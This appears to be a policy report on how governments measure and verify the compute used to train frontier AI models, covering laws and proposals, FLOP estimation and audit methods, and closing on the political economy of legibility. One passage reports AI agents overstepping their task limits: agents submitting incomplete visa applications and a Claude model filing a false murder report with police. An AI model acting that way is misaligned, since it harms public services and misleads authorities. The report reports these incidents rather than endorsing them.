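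These powers all relate to particular models. The AI Act does not generally require companies to report how many chips they own or where they are, so the Commission learns how much computing power went into a model but does not receive an inventory of the company's clusters. To request one, an official would have to explain why it was necessary for checking compliance with the act. On paper, at least, the EU gets less information that would help it take over computing power than the US would have had under the 2024 proposal.

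### Laws that use compute as a trigger

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model when they release it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

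Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Normally every three months, they must send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including some that are never released to customers.

None of these documents has to include training compute. The law also doesn't require companies to register, so each company decides for itself whether its model is above the threshold. The state has no list of training runs to check against. If a company gets the answer wrong or avoids checking, California would most likely find out from a whistleblower, whom the law protects, or from the company's own publicity.

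New York's lawmakers rewrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it took effect, bringing it much closer to California's law. Its deadline for reporting an incident is shorter than California's, at 72 hours, and the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file details of who owns them. Unlike California, the office will know which companies consider themselves covered, but it won't receive a compute figure for each model.

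Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely mirroring the other two, and the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds all three very similar in scope and substance. The main difference is that Illinois requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor with access to a company's records might notice a large model that the company had left out of its filings, even if no state official saw the compute figure.

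South Korea's AI Basic Act similarly requires the company responsible for a system above a compute threshold to assess and reduce the system's risks, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 FLOP. The ministry can infer from a submission that the company has a system above the threshold, but the law doesn't require a separate compute report. The penalties are far smaller than in Europe or California. The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won for disobeying a corrective order, and it promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

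China has no comparable duty in its main rules on generative AI. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if it offers the public a service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. These duties apply regardless of the model's size, so even a small chatbot may need a filing. The measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, however large they are. The Chinese authorities see many models before release and can demand explanations of training data and algorithms, but the rules are based on a model's effect on public debate and are badly suited to overseeing large unreleased models for safety.

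### Washington without a reporting law

After revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration went more than a year without mandatory reporting. It returned to the subject in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find flaws in software. A draft order would have given the government 90 days to examine new models before release. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

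President Trump signed that version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It covers models based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, which agencies measure with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order specifies that its section on this process does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

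Officials can run these tests only once a model exists, and because the threshold is secret, developers cannot tell in advance whether they will cross it. The 30-day period also comes before a release, so the order does little about models that a company keeps internal. More fundamentally, the Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

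So far, the government has had ways of persuading developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, OpenAI's statement is good evidence that a supposedly voluntary request changed the timing of a release.

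Agencies finished the details of the voluntary framework in August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the document. Participating companies presumably know what the government has asked of them, but their customers, smaller competitors and Congress know much less.

The administration's next step was another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it on 29 September, agreeing to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how their models behave. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the accord seems to have no legal force. President Trump called its principles "morally binding",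 according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology.

Five days later he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton has told companies to report incidents, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

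The immediate cause was new incidents at Anthropic. During tests between May and August, its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, and a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force responded that telling the government and repairing the damage was "not optional". The task force did not specify a penalty for a late report.

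Clayton has cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He seems to mean incident reports, and neither he nor his colleagues have publicly proposed compute reports. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims for itself, possibly with help from outside auditors, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. An auditor could use compute records for this, but Kupor did not go into that detail. President Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so any mandatory scheme would require that he change his mind or that regulation be defined very narrowly.

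### Proposals before Congress

The most developed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other substantial modifications.

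The bill's heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending as well as its compute. A developer with revenue above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to register with a new under secretary of commerce, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would face continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also lists a duty on all covered developers to report critical safety incidents. The registry would be public, so anyone could see which large companies had crossed the compute threshold, but not by how much or with which chips.

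Under the bill, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. At least every two years, they would have to consider whether to raise it, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Raising it would spare companies from the bill's requirements as very large training runs become common. But officials could not lower it if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models using less compute than the threshold.

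Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a rival plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in August. It starts from the same threshold of 10^26 operations but would have the regulator adjust the threshold as it becomes less reliable, and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. It would also cover only developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

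ARI's plan is the only one of these American proposals that would make companies report how they use their compute. Every quarter, a developer would report how far AI systems had taken over its research, including the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories. It would also report how much of that work a person had checked. If the situation changed materially between filings, the company would have four business days to tell the government. ARI borrowed this timetable from the reports American public companies file for investors.

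A count of training operations cannot show whether AI is speeding up the development of more AI. Existing rules do not require developers to disclose most of the information that could, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

ARI would keep most of the filings confidential and publish an annual summary of the combined results. The filings would show the government a company's research in detail, but shares of compute reveal less about its assets than an inventory would. If a developer reports that autonomous work uses 30% of the computing power in one category, officials still don't know how many chips that is or where they are. They could probably find out during an examination, since the plan requires companies to keep internal records that examiners can access.

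Interest in such disclosure grew in the autumn. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presented ARI's framework as a possible model while Clayton's task force was working out the government's relationship with developers. By late November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws.

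Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She may be able to, because Democrats won the House and the Senate in November. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so she would have to reintroduce hers, and President Trump could still veto it.

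## How is the figure calculated, and can a regulator check it?

A developer that notifies the European Commission of a large training run must estimate the run's compute, often before the run begins. It can calculate this from the model's design or from the chips that will train it. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, or any other, provided that the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%. The Commission says the guidelines are not legally binding, but that it will follow them when enforcing the AI Act.

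### Counting from the model

For most large language models, the developer needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, counting repeats.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token to make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

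Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 33.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.33 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

This is the threshold in California's law and most of the American proposals.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to total training compute. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model had only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much.

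The formula is for dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. For a mixture-of-experts model, the developer should count only the parameters that each token uses. If a 500-billion-parameter model used 50 billion for each token, counting all 500 billion would make the estimate ten times too high. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in an input to one another. This is negligible for a large model with inputs of moderate length, but it grows as the inputs get longer.

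### Counting from the chips

The hardware method has four terms:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, which manufacturers publish. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, for one another and for repairs. L is the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose the developer trains the same model on 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. The cluster has a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes

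10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

The developer can measure its utilisation. An outsider who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, has to assume a figure.

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated total for a 29-day run | Time needed to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 39 days |
| 40% | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days |
| 50% | 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP | 23 days |

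With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, an analyst who assumed 30% utilisation would conclude that the run was exempt, while one who assumed 50% would conclude that it was covered. The Commission had to make such an assumption for one of its examples, because it knew only that training had taken 370,000 H100 hours. It assumed 50% utilisation and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but at 30% the result would have been about 4 × 10^23.

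Using the wrong peak speed can also distort the figure. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so an analyst who used the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would get about half the true total.

Even an honest developer can get different answers from the two methods. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. The chips do this extra work, but the formula based on parameters and tokens doesn't include it. The Commission lets developers leave it out, so a developer using the hardware method may have to subtract it.

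### Which operations belong in the total

Frontier developers do a lot of computing besides the main training run, and someone has to decide how much of it to count. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that ambiguity about what to count creates loopholes. They also want accounting rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risks.

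The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It applies this rule as follows when deciding whether a model has crossed the 10^25 threshold.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, at least for the computation that updates the model; the guidelines do not name it |
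| Generating synthetic training data that the developer keeps private | Yes, including samples it throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training the larger model from which a distilled model learns | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
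| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |

These choices can decide whether a developer has to notify the Commission. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, generating private synthetic data takes 10^24, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take another 2 × 10^24. Pre-training alone is below the European threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above it. With an error of 30% either way, the true figure could be between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty, so an official can question these when an estimate falls just below the threshold.

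The guidelines don't mention failed training runs by name, so it is unclear how they count. The Commission excludes compute that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. If a developer abandons a run and starts again from scratch, the abandoned compute seems to fall under that exclusion. If it restarts from weights saved halfway through, the compute used up to that point contributed to the finished model and should count. The reported total can therefore be much lower than the compute the company needed to produce the model.

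Synthetic data can be surprisingly expensive. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the model only has to run forwards. If the 500-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens, the total is

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the developer keeps the best tenth of the generated data and trains the model on it. That training takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to generate the data. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best ten.

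Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. The model attempts many tasks, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Computation that directly updates the weights clearly counts. Generating the attempts presumably counts too, since they are much like private synthetic data, but the Commission should confirm this. A developer that applied the simple formula only to its pre-training tokens would leave out all of this computation.

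A company that modifies someone else's model compares its own compute with a third of the original total to determine whether it is responsible for the modified model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for a company that cannot know or estimate the original figure. The modified model's total also includes the compute used to train the original. If a company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that took 9 × 10^24, it passes the one-third threshold and the new model's total is 1.3 × 10^25, even though neither company used 10^25 by itself.

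Leaving out evaluations is sensible, because a developer close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. But the exclusion also shows why the rules are hard to check. Two jobs can use the same chips for the same number of hours, but only one may count, depending on what the developer did with the results.

### Checking a run that the developer has declared

All of these figures come from the developer's own records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU's AI Act and the rescinded US order both relied on companies to report their own compute. Both of these and Britain's voluntary system lacked an independent technical way to verify the numbers.

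A regulator can begin by asking for the inputs to both formulas. If the parameters and tokens give 10^26 FLOP but the chips and running time give 3 × 10^25, the developer has made a mistake or left something out. Agreement between the two results is less informative, because the developer supplied both sets of inputs.

Compute providers can supply independent evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that providers already collect billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. In the worked example, 100,000 chips running for 29 days should appear on the bill as about 69 million chip-hours. Even at full speed, those chips could not have done more than 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so the regulator can set an upper limit without guessing the utilisation. A reported total of 10^26 operations implies 40% utilisation, which is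 plausible. If the developer reported 2 × 10^25, utilisation would be only 8%, and an official would want to know what else the chips were doing.

Ansari rates these records as usable now. He also describes a proposal in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold.

Ansari also reports that researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result applies to cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who try to disguise their workloads. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic that cloud providers could detect workloads arranged to avoid regulation, given realistic assumptions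 about what providers can see.

Providers' records are less useful for applying the counting rules. Heim and colleagues found that providers could not verify details such as the type of training data or whether the customer ran a particular evaluation without direct access to the customer's code and data. Only the first of these two uses counts, but a bill for five million chip-hours looks the same whether the customer generated training data or tested the model.

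The other difficulty is that some leading developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do. Google's cloud records would be an independent check on a customer's figure, but not on Google's own. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to in-house computing as to rented computing. This would close a gap in the law, but the regulator would still rely on the developer's own records.

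Electricity is one of the few inputs that even a company with its own data centres often buys from someone else. At the rate Sastry and colleagues calculated for Amazon's cluster, 100,000 H100s would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, or roughly 87 million kilowatt-hours over 29 days. A utility's meter readings could confirm that a facility had used about that much. Ansari considers power monitoring good enough only for coarse detection, because a climate simulation can look much like AI training. He found no published study of how often it raises false alarms.

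### Finding runs that nobody has declared

A regulator could verify every figure it received and still miss a training run that a company never reported. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors have to check both that the computing power they can see matches the company's account of it and that the company isn't using other computing power they can't see.

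A cluster inventory helps with both, but by itself it gives only an upper limit. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000-chip cluster can do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for three runs at the American threshold. The inventory is more useful when an auditor compares it with a record of the work. If the chips were available for 216 million chip-hours in the quarter and the company can account for only 150 million, including idle time, the auditor knows that 66 million are missing from the record.

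*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a technical version of this comparison. The operator of a known cluster would give an auditor evidence that the cluster had run no undeclared workloads. The auditor would check that the operator could not have tampered with the evidence and that the operator's account was consistent with it. Checking whether the declared workloads complied with the rules would be a separate task.

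Finding all the chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China in general. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has also identified the facilities that house about 15% of all the chips, although it looked only for large sites it could verify from public sources.

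Those results are encouraging for a regulator that mainly wants to watch a few leading companies. Most of the chips have known owners, and a government could demand sales records that Epoch AI could not see. Koopmanschap and Barten think that authorities could track new chips from the factory and monitor declared facilities even if breaking the rules took less computing. Searching for undeclared facilities would then become much less reliable, because small ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which could be considerable.

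An official can verify a declared run with its technical details and perhaps a bill. Ruling out undeclared runs requires giving the government much more information, something close to a complete list of the company's chips and their locations.

### Audits and chips that record their own use

An auditor inside the company can resolve questions that a bill or inventory can't answer, by looking at job records, asking engineers why a run stopped and checking whether synthetic data ended up in the training set. If the developer saves its weights at intervals, the auditor can also take one saved copy, rerun the next stretch of training on the declared data and check whether the result matches the next copy.

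AI auditing is still some way from this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. An annual audit like the one in Illinois's new law could probably catch careless accounting, but would offer much less protection against deliberate deception.

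Chips could in principle measure their own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, suggests that such hardware could produce verifiable reports of how much compute a developer used while protecting its confidential information. H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory use and power. But engineers designed these counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company that wants to falsify the record.

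More secure designs exist on paper. One would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Another would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. A government that started now could therefore have to wait until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

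Some of these designs limit computation as well as count it. In one, a chip has an allowance that runs down as it calculates; in another, it stops when it reaches a preset total. A government that controlled the allowance could cut off a company's computing power without sending anyone to the data centre. Lawmakers who want only to measure computation would have to make sure that the design they chose could not also be used to shut chips off.

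Auditors could avoid relying on the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design with taps on the network cables, repeated calculations and physical monitoring, so that neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment. But in August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, was still recommending that someone build a fully verifiable data centre and start the necessary research programmes.

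| Method | What it can check | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider's records | Chip-hours and a ceiling on total operations | Usable now, according to Ansari |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Usable now with cooperative customers; needs engineering work for others |
| Power monitoring | Whether a facility is using about as much electricity as expected | Usable now for coarse checks |
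| Chip inventory | How much computing a company could do | Researchers have traced most chips to owners, but not to particular buildings |
| Outside audit | Whether the company counted the right work | In use, but below the standards of other industries |
| On-chip metering | Operations actually performed | Needs research and development |
| Network taps and repeated calculation | Whether a cluster ran undeclared work | Designs and research proposals |

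Much of the research behind the less mature methods is about treaties, in which one government might have to check on a hostile one. A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can question employees under oath, protect whistleblowers and punish executives who lie. The forecasting group AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company allocates its compute if the penalties were harsh, although it would still prefer to have auditors in the company. Ansari likewise argues that nobody should expect tamper-proof hardware and that it's enough for tampering to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections. Existing tools seem adequate for checking roughly how much compute went into a declared run, but they are much weaker as proof that no other runs took place.

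### The November 2026 proposal for verified disclosures

Members of the same group have published the most detailed recent plan for checking all of a company's computing. Lifland made the case for verified compute allocation disclosures on 10 November 2026, and a week later Dean and Larsen published their method of logging, sorting and auditing workloads. They want AI companies to use less of their compute to make models more capable, and a company that promises this needs a way to prove it has done so.

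For research jobs, the company's log would record the owner, the chip type, the chip-hours, the code and the datasets. It would also record which AI agent started the job and any jobs that followed from it. For jobs that answer questions, the log would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used in training. It would include transcripts unless the company had agreed not to keep the customer's data.

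The company would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. The result depends on the conversion rate. If a company uses 100,000 H100s for customers and 50,000 newer chips for research, research accounts for 50% of its compute if each new chip counts as two H100s, but 60% if each counts as three. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish the rates. Unlike a FLOP total, this measure doesn't depend on utilisation, so an inefficiently used chip counts the same as one running close to its peak.

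AI systems and people would then separate capabilities work from everything else. Dean and Larsen would count any job that helps make models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that many cases are borderline. In August, AI Futures Project had suggested making companies publish the code and results of whatever they counted as safety research, so that they would gain little by labeling commercially valuable work as safety research.

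Besides the percentages, each disclosure would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in that class, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. Readers might still miss it if the company did not describe it honestly.

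Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them as soon as possible to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect a chief executive who could be punished for a false figure to have the company check its numbers carefully. They acknowledge that executives could still lie, staff could mislead their leaders, and a company could gradually adopt favourable classifications without anyone deciding to deceive.

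Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have much stronger reasons to misreport. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under considerable pressure to misreport. They base this figure on reasoning about how the scheme would perform, not on a trial. It would hold only if the logs covered practically all of the company's computing, the auditor had enough access to test them, and the company and auditor agreed on what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail, so 6% is best read as a design target.

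Even if they are right, how much a 6% error matters depends on what the regulator wants to know. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a disclosed figure of 64% for capabilities research could really be 70%, which would hardly change anyone's view of the company. But Dean and Larsen also discuss capping this research at 15%, and a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, which is 40% above the limit.

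The margin is even larger relative to a single training run. For a company with a million chips like those in the worked example, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is nearly twice the American threshold. Even with accurate allocation figures, a regulator would still need developers to report each large training run individually.

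## Why might an observable resource be easier to take?

The chip inventory that a regulator needs to rule out undeclared training runs would also help a government that wanted to take the chips. Political economists have studied this problem in older settings, mainly harvests, land and personal income. In their models, better information often lets a ruler take more, but only if the ruler can seize what it observes and doesn't lose too much by doing so.

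### Legibility

The political scientist James C. Scott uses the word "legibility" for how easily an outside official can identify and measure a community's people, places and property. One of his examples, in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), is a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work well for locals, but several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs to know that this one is Route 77.

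Surnames solved a similar problem for tax collectors. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent surname, so an official looking for a particular John had to ask the neighbours, who could mislead him. Local elites often kept officials ignorant on purpose. Scott describes permanent surnames, land surveys, censuses and standard weights as ways for states to manage without local guides.

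A government can use legibility for many purposes. In a passage quoted in *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), Scott lists taxation, conscription and the prevention of rebellion. He also accepts that a state needs legibility both to pay benefits to disabled people and to watch its political enemies.

Officials usually record only what they need, and they sometimes change what they are recording to make it easier to record. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters counted saleable timber and ignored the fodder, fruit and medicines that people took from the forest. They then replanted whole forests with a single species in straight rows, partly because this made the trees easier to count. In a 2010 Cato Unbound commentary on Scott's work, Jacob T. Levy adds that planners who reshape society in this way often do learn much of what they need to administer it.

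Owners can also respond by reducing what the state counts. France once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside, so peasants built houses with as few openings as possible. The government could make up the lost revenue by charging more per opening, but Scott writes that the damage to rural health lasted for generations.

### A ruler, a farmer and a signal

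Scott explains how states acquire information, but not exactly when more information leads a ruler to take more. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017), in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*, answer that question with a principal–agent model, in which one party depends on the work of another and can't see how hard the other is working. The principal is a ruler who owns the land, and the agent is a farmer who works one plot of it. Each year goes as follows:

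1. The ruler sets a basic wage and a bonus for a large harvest, and decides whether to threaten the farmer with eviction.
2. The farmer decides whether to work hard, without knowing whether growing conditions will be good.
3. The harvest is large if the farmer worked hard and conditions were good. Otherwise it is small.
4. The ruler sees the size of the harvest and a signal about conditions, such as the height of the Nile flood.
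5. The ruler pays the farmer. If the harvest was small but the signal was good, the ruler may suspect laziness and replace the farmer.

The signal is correct with probability q, which ranges from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1 (always right). Mayshar and colleagues call this accuracy "transparency". It measures how well the ruler can tell a lazy farmer from an unlucky one.

The ruler can motivate the farmer with the bonus alone. In the paper's numerical example, the average harvest is worth 1, the farmer needs at least 0.1 on average to make hard work worthwhile, and conditions are good in 80% of years. The farmer collects the bonus only in those years, so it has to be at least 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125.

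Threatening eviction lets the ruler pay a smaller bonus, since the farmer also works to keep the plot. A more accurate signal strengthens this motive because it makes a lazy farmer more likely to be caught. It also makes the plot more valuable to keep, since a hard-working farmer is less likely to lose it by mistake.

But eviction is expensive for the ruler, who loses output while finding and training a replacement. It is also always a mistake in this model, because the ruler sets the terms so that every farmer chooses to work hard. The chance of evicting a hard-working farmer in a given year is

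(1 − p) × (1 − q)

where p is the probability of good conditions. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, the chance is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

In the example, food and effort cost the farmer 0.6 a year, and each eviction costs the ruler two average harvests. The formulas in Mayshar and colleagues then give these results:

| Accuracy of the signal | Bonus payments saved by threatening eviction | Expected cost of mistaken evictions | Does the ruler use the threat? | Farmer's income | Ruler's income |
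|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.063 | 0.080 | No | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 85% | 0.065 | 0.060 | Yes | 0.635 | 0.305 |
| 90% | 0.067 | 0.040 | Yes | 0.633 | 0.327 |
| 100% | 0.071 | 0 | Yes | 0.629 | 0.371 |

The ruler starts using the threat when accuracy reaches about 84%. Below that, better information changes nothing, so a ruler whose signal improves from 60% to 80% still gives the full bonus. As accuracy rises past the threshold, the ruler's income grows and the farmer's falls. With a perfect signal, the farmer has 0.03 left after food and effort, compared with 0.10 under a poorly informed ruler.

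Most of the ruler's gain from better information comes from fewer mistaken evictions. As accuracy rises from 80% to 100%, the ruler's savings on bonuses grow only slightly, while the cost of mistaken evictions falls from 0.080 to zero.

Total output is lowest when the ruler knows just enough to use the threat of eviction. At 85% accuracy, 3% of hard-working farmers lose their plots each year, and evictions use up 6% of the average harvest. Nobody loses a plot if the ruler is badly informed or perfectly informed, but the farmer is much poorer under a perfectly informed ruler.

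Mayshar and colleagues use these results to explain property rights. A ruler who can't tell why a harvest was small does better by never evicting anyone, so the farmer in effect owns the land, even if the ruler is neither kind nor bound by law. By the same logic, the farmer would lose that security if the ruler's information became good enough.

The model also includes a governor, who collects the revenue and may hide part of it from a king. Suppose a district yields 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one. A king who can't tell good years from bad accepts 60 every year, and the governor keeps the other 40 in good years. If the king gets an accurate enough signal of the harvest, he can claim part of the 40 by threatening to dismiss the governor. Better information can therefore help a central ruler take more from local officials, even if farmers pay no more than before.

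The model leaves out several things that matter outside ancient farming: long-term investment by farmers, foreign rivals to the ruler, and better places for an evicted farmer to go. Mayshar and colleagues also assume that the ruler can use force, so they count a local elite's control over irrigation water as a form of transparency, even though controlling someone's water is more than knowing about their crops. Measuring the effect of information alone requires separating it from the ability to take.

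### Knowing about a resource and being able to take it

An authority may know all about a resource that it can't easily take, or be unable to find one that it could otherwise take easily.

Cassava is a hard crop to take. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with cereals such as wheat. Farmers can dig up cassava at any time of year, it rots soon after harvest, and such roots are about 70% water, which makes them heavy to transport. A ruler could know exactly how much cassava grew in a distant village and still be unable to feed an army with it. Wheat ripens all at once and can be stored for months, so a tax collector can take it away in one visit.

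Gold, by contrast, is durable, valuable and easy to carry off, but its owner can hide it. A ruler might only need to learn where the gold is to take it, whereas even a perfect survey of the cassava fields would do little to help the ruler take the crop.

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the two properties interact. An owner has an asset worth 100. A ruler can take half of whatever part of it the ruler can see, and enforcement costs 30 however much the ruler takes. The ruler's net gain is

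value × share seen × share of that which the ruler can take − cost of enforcement

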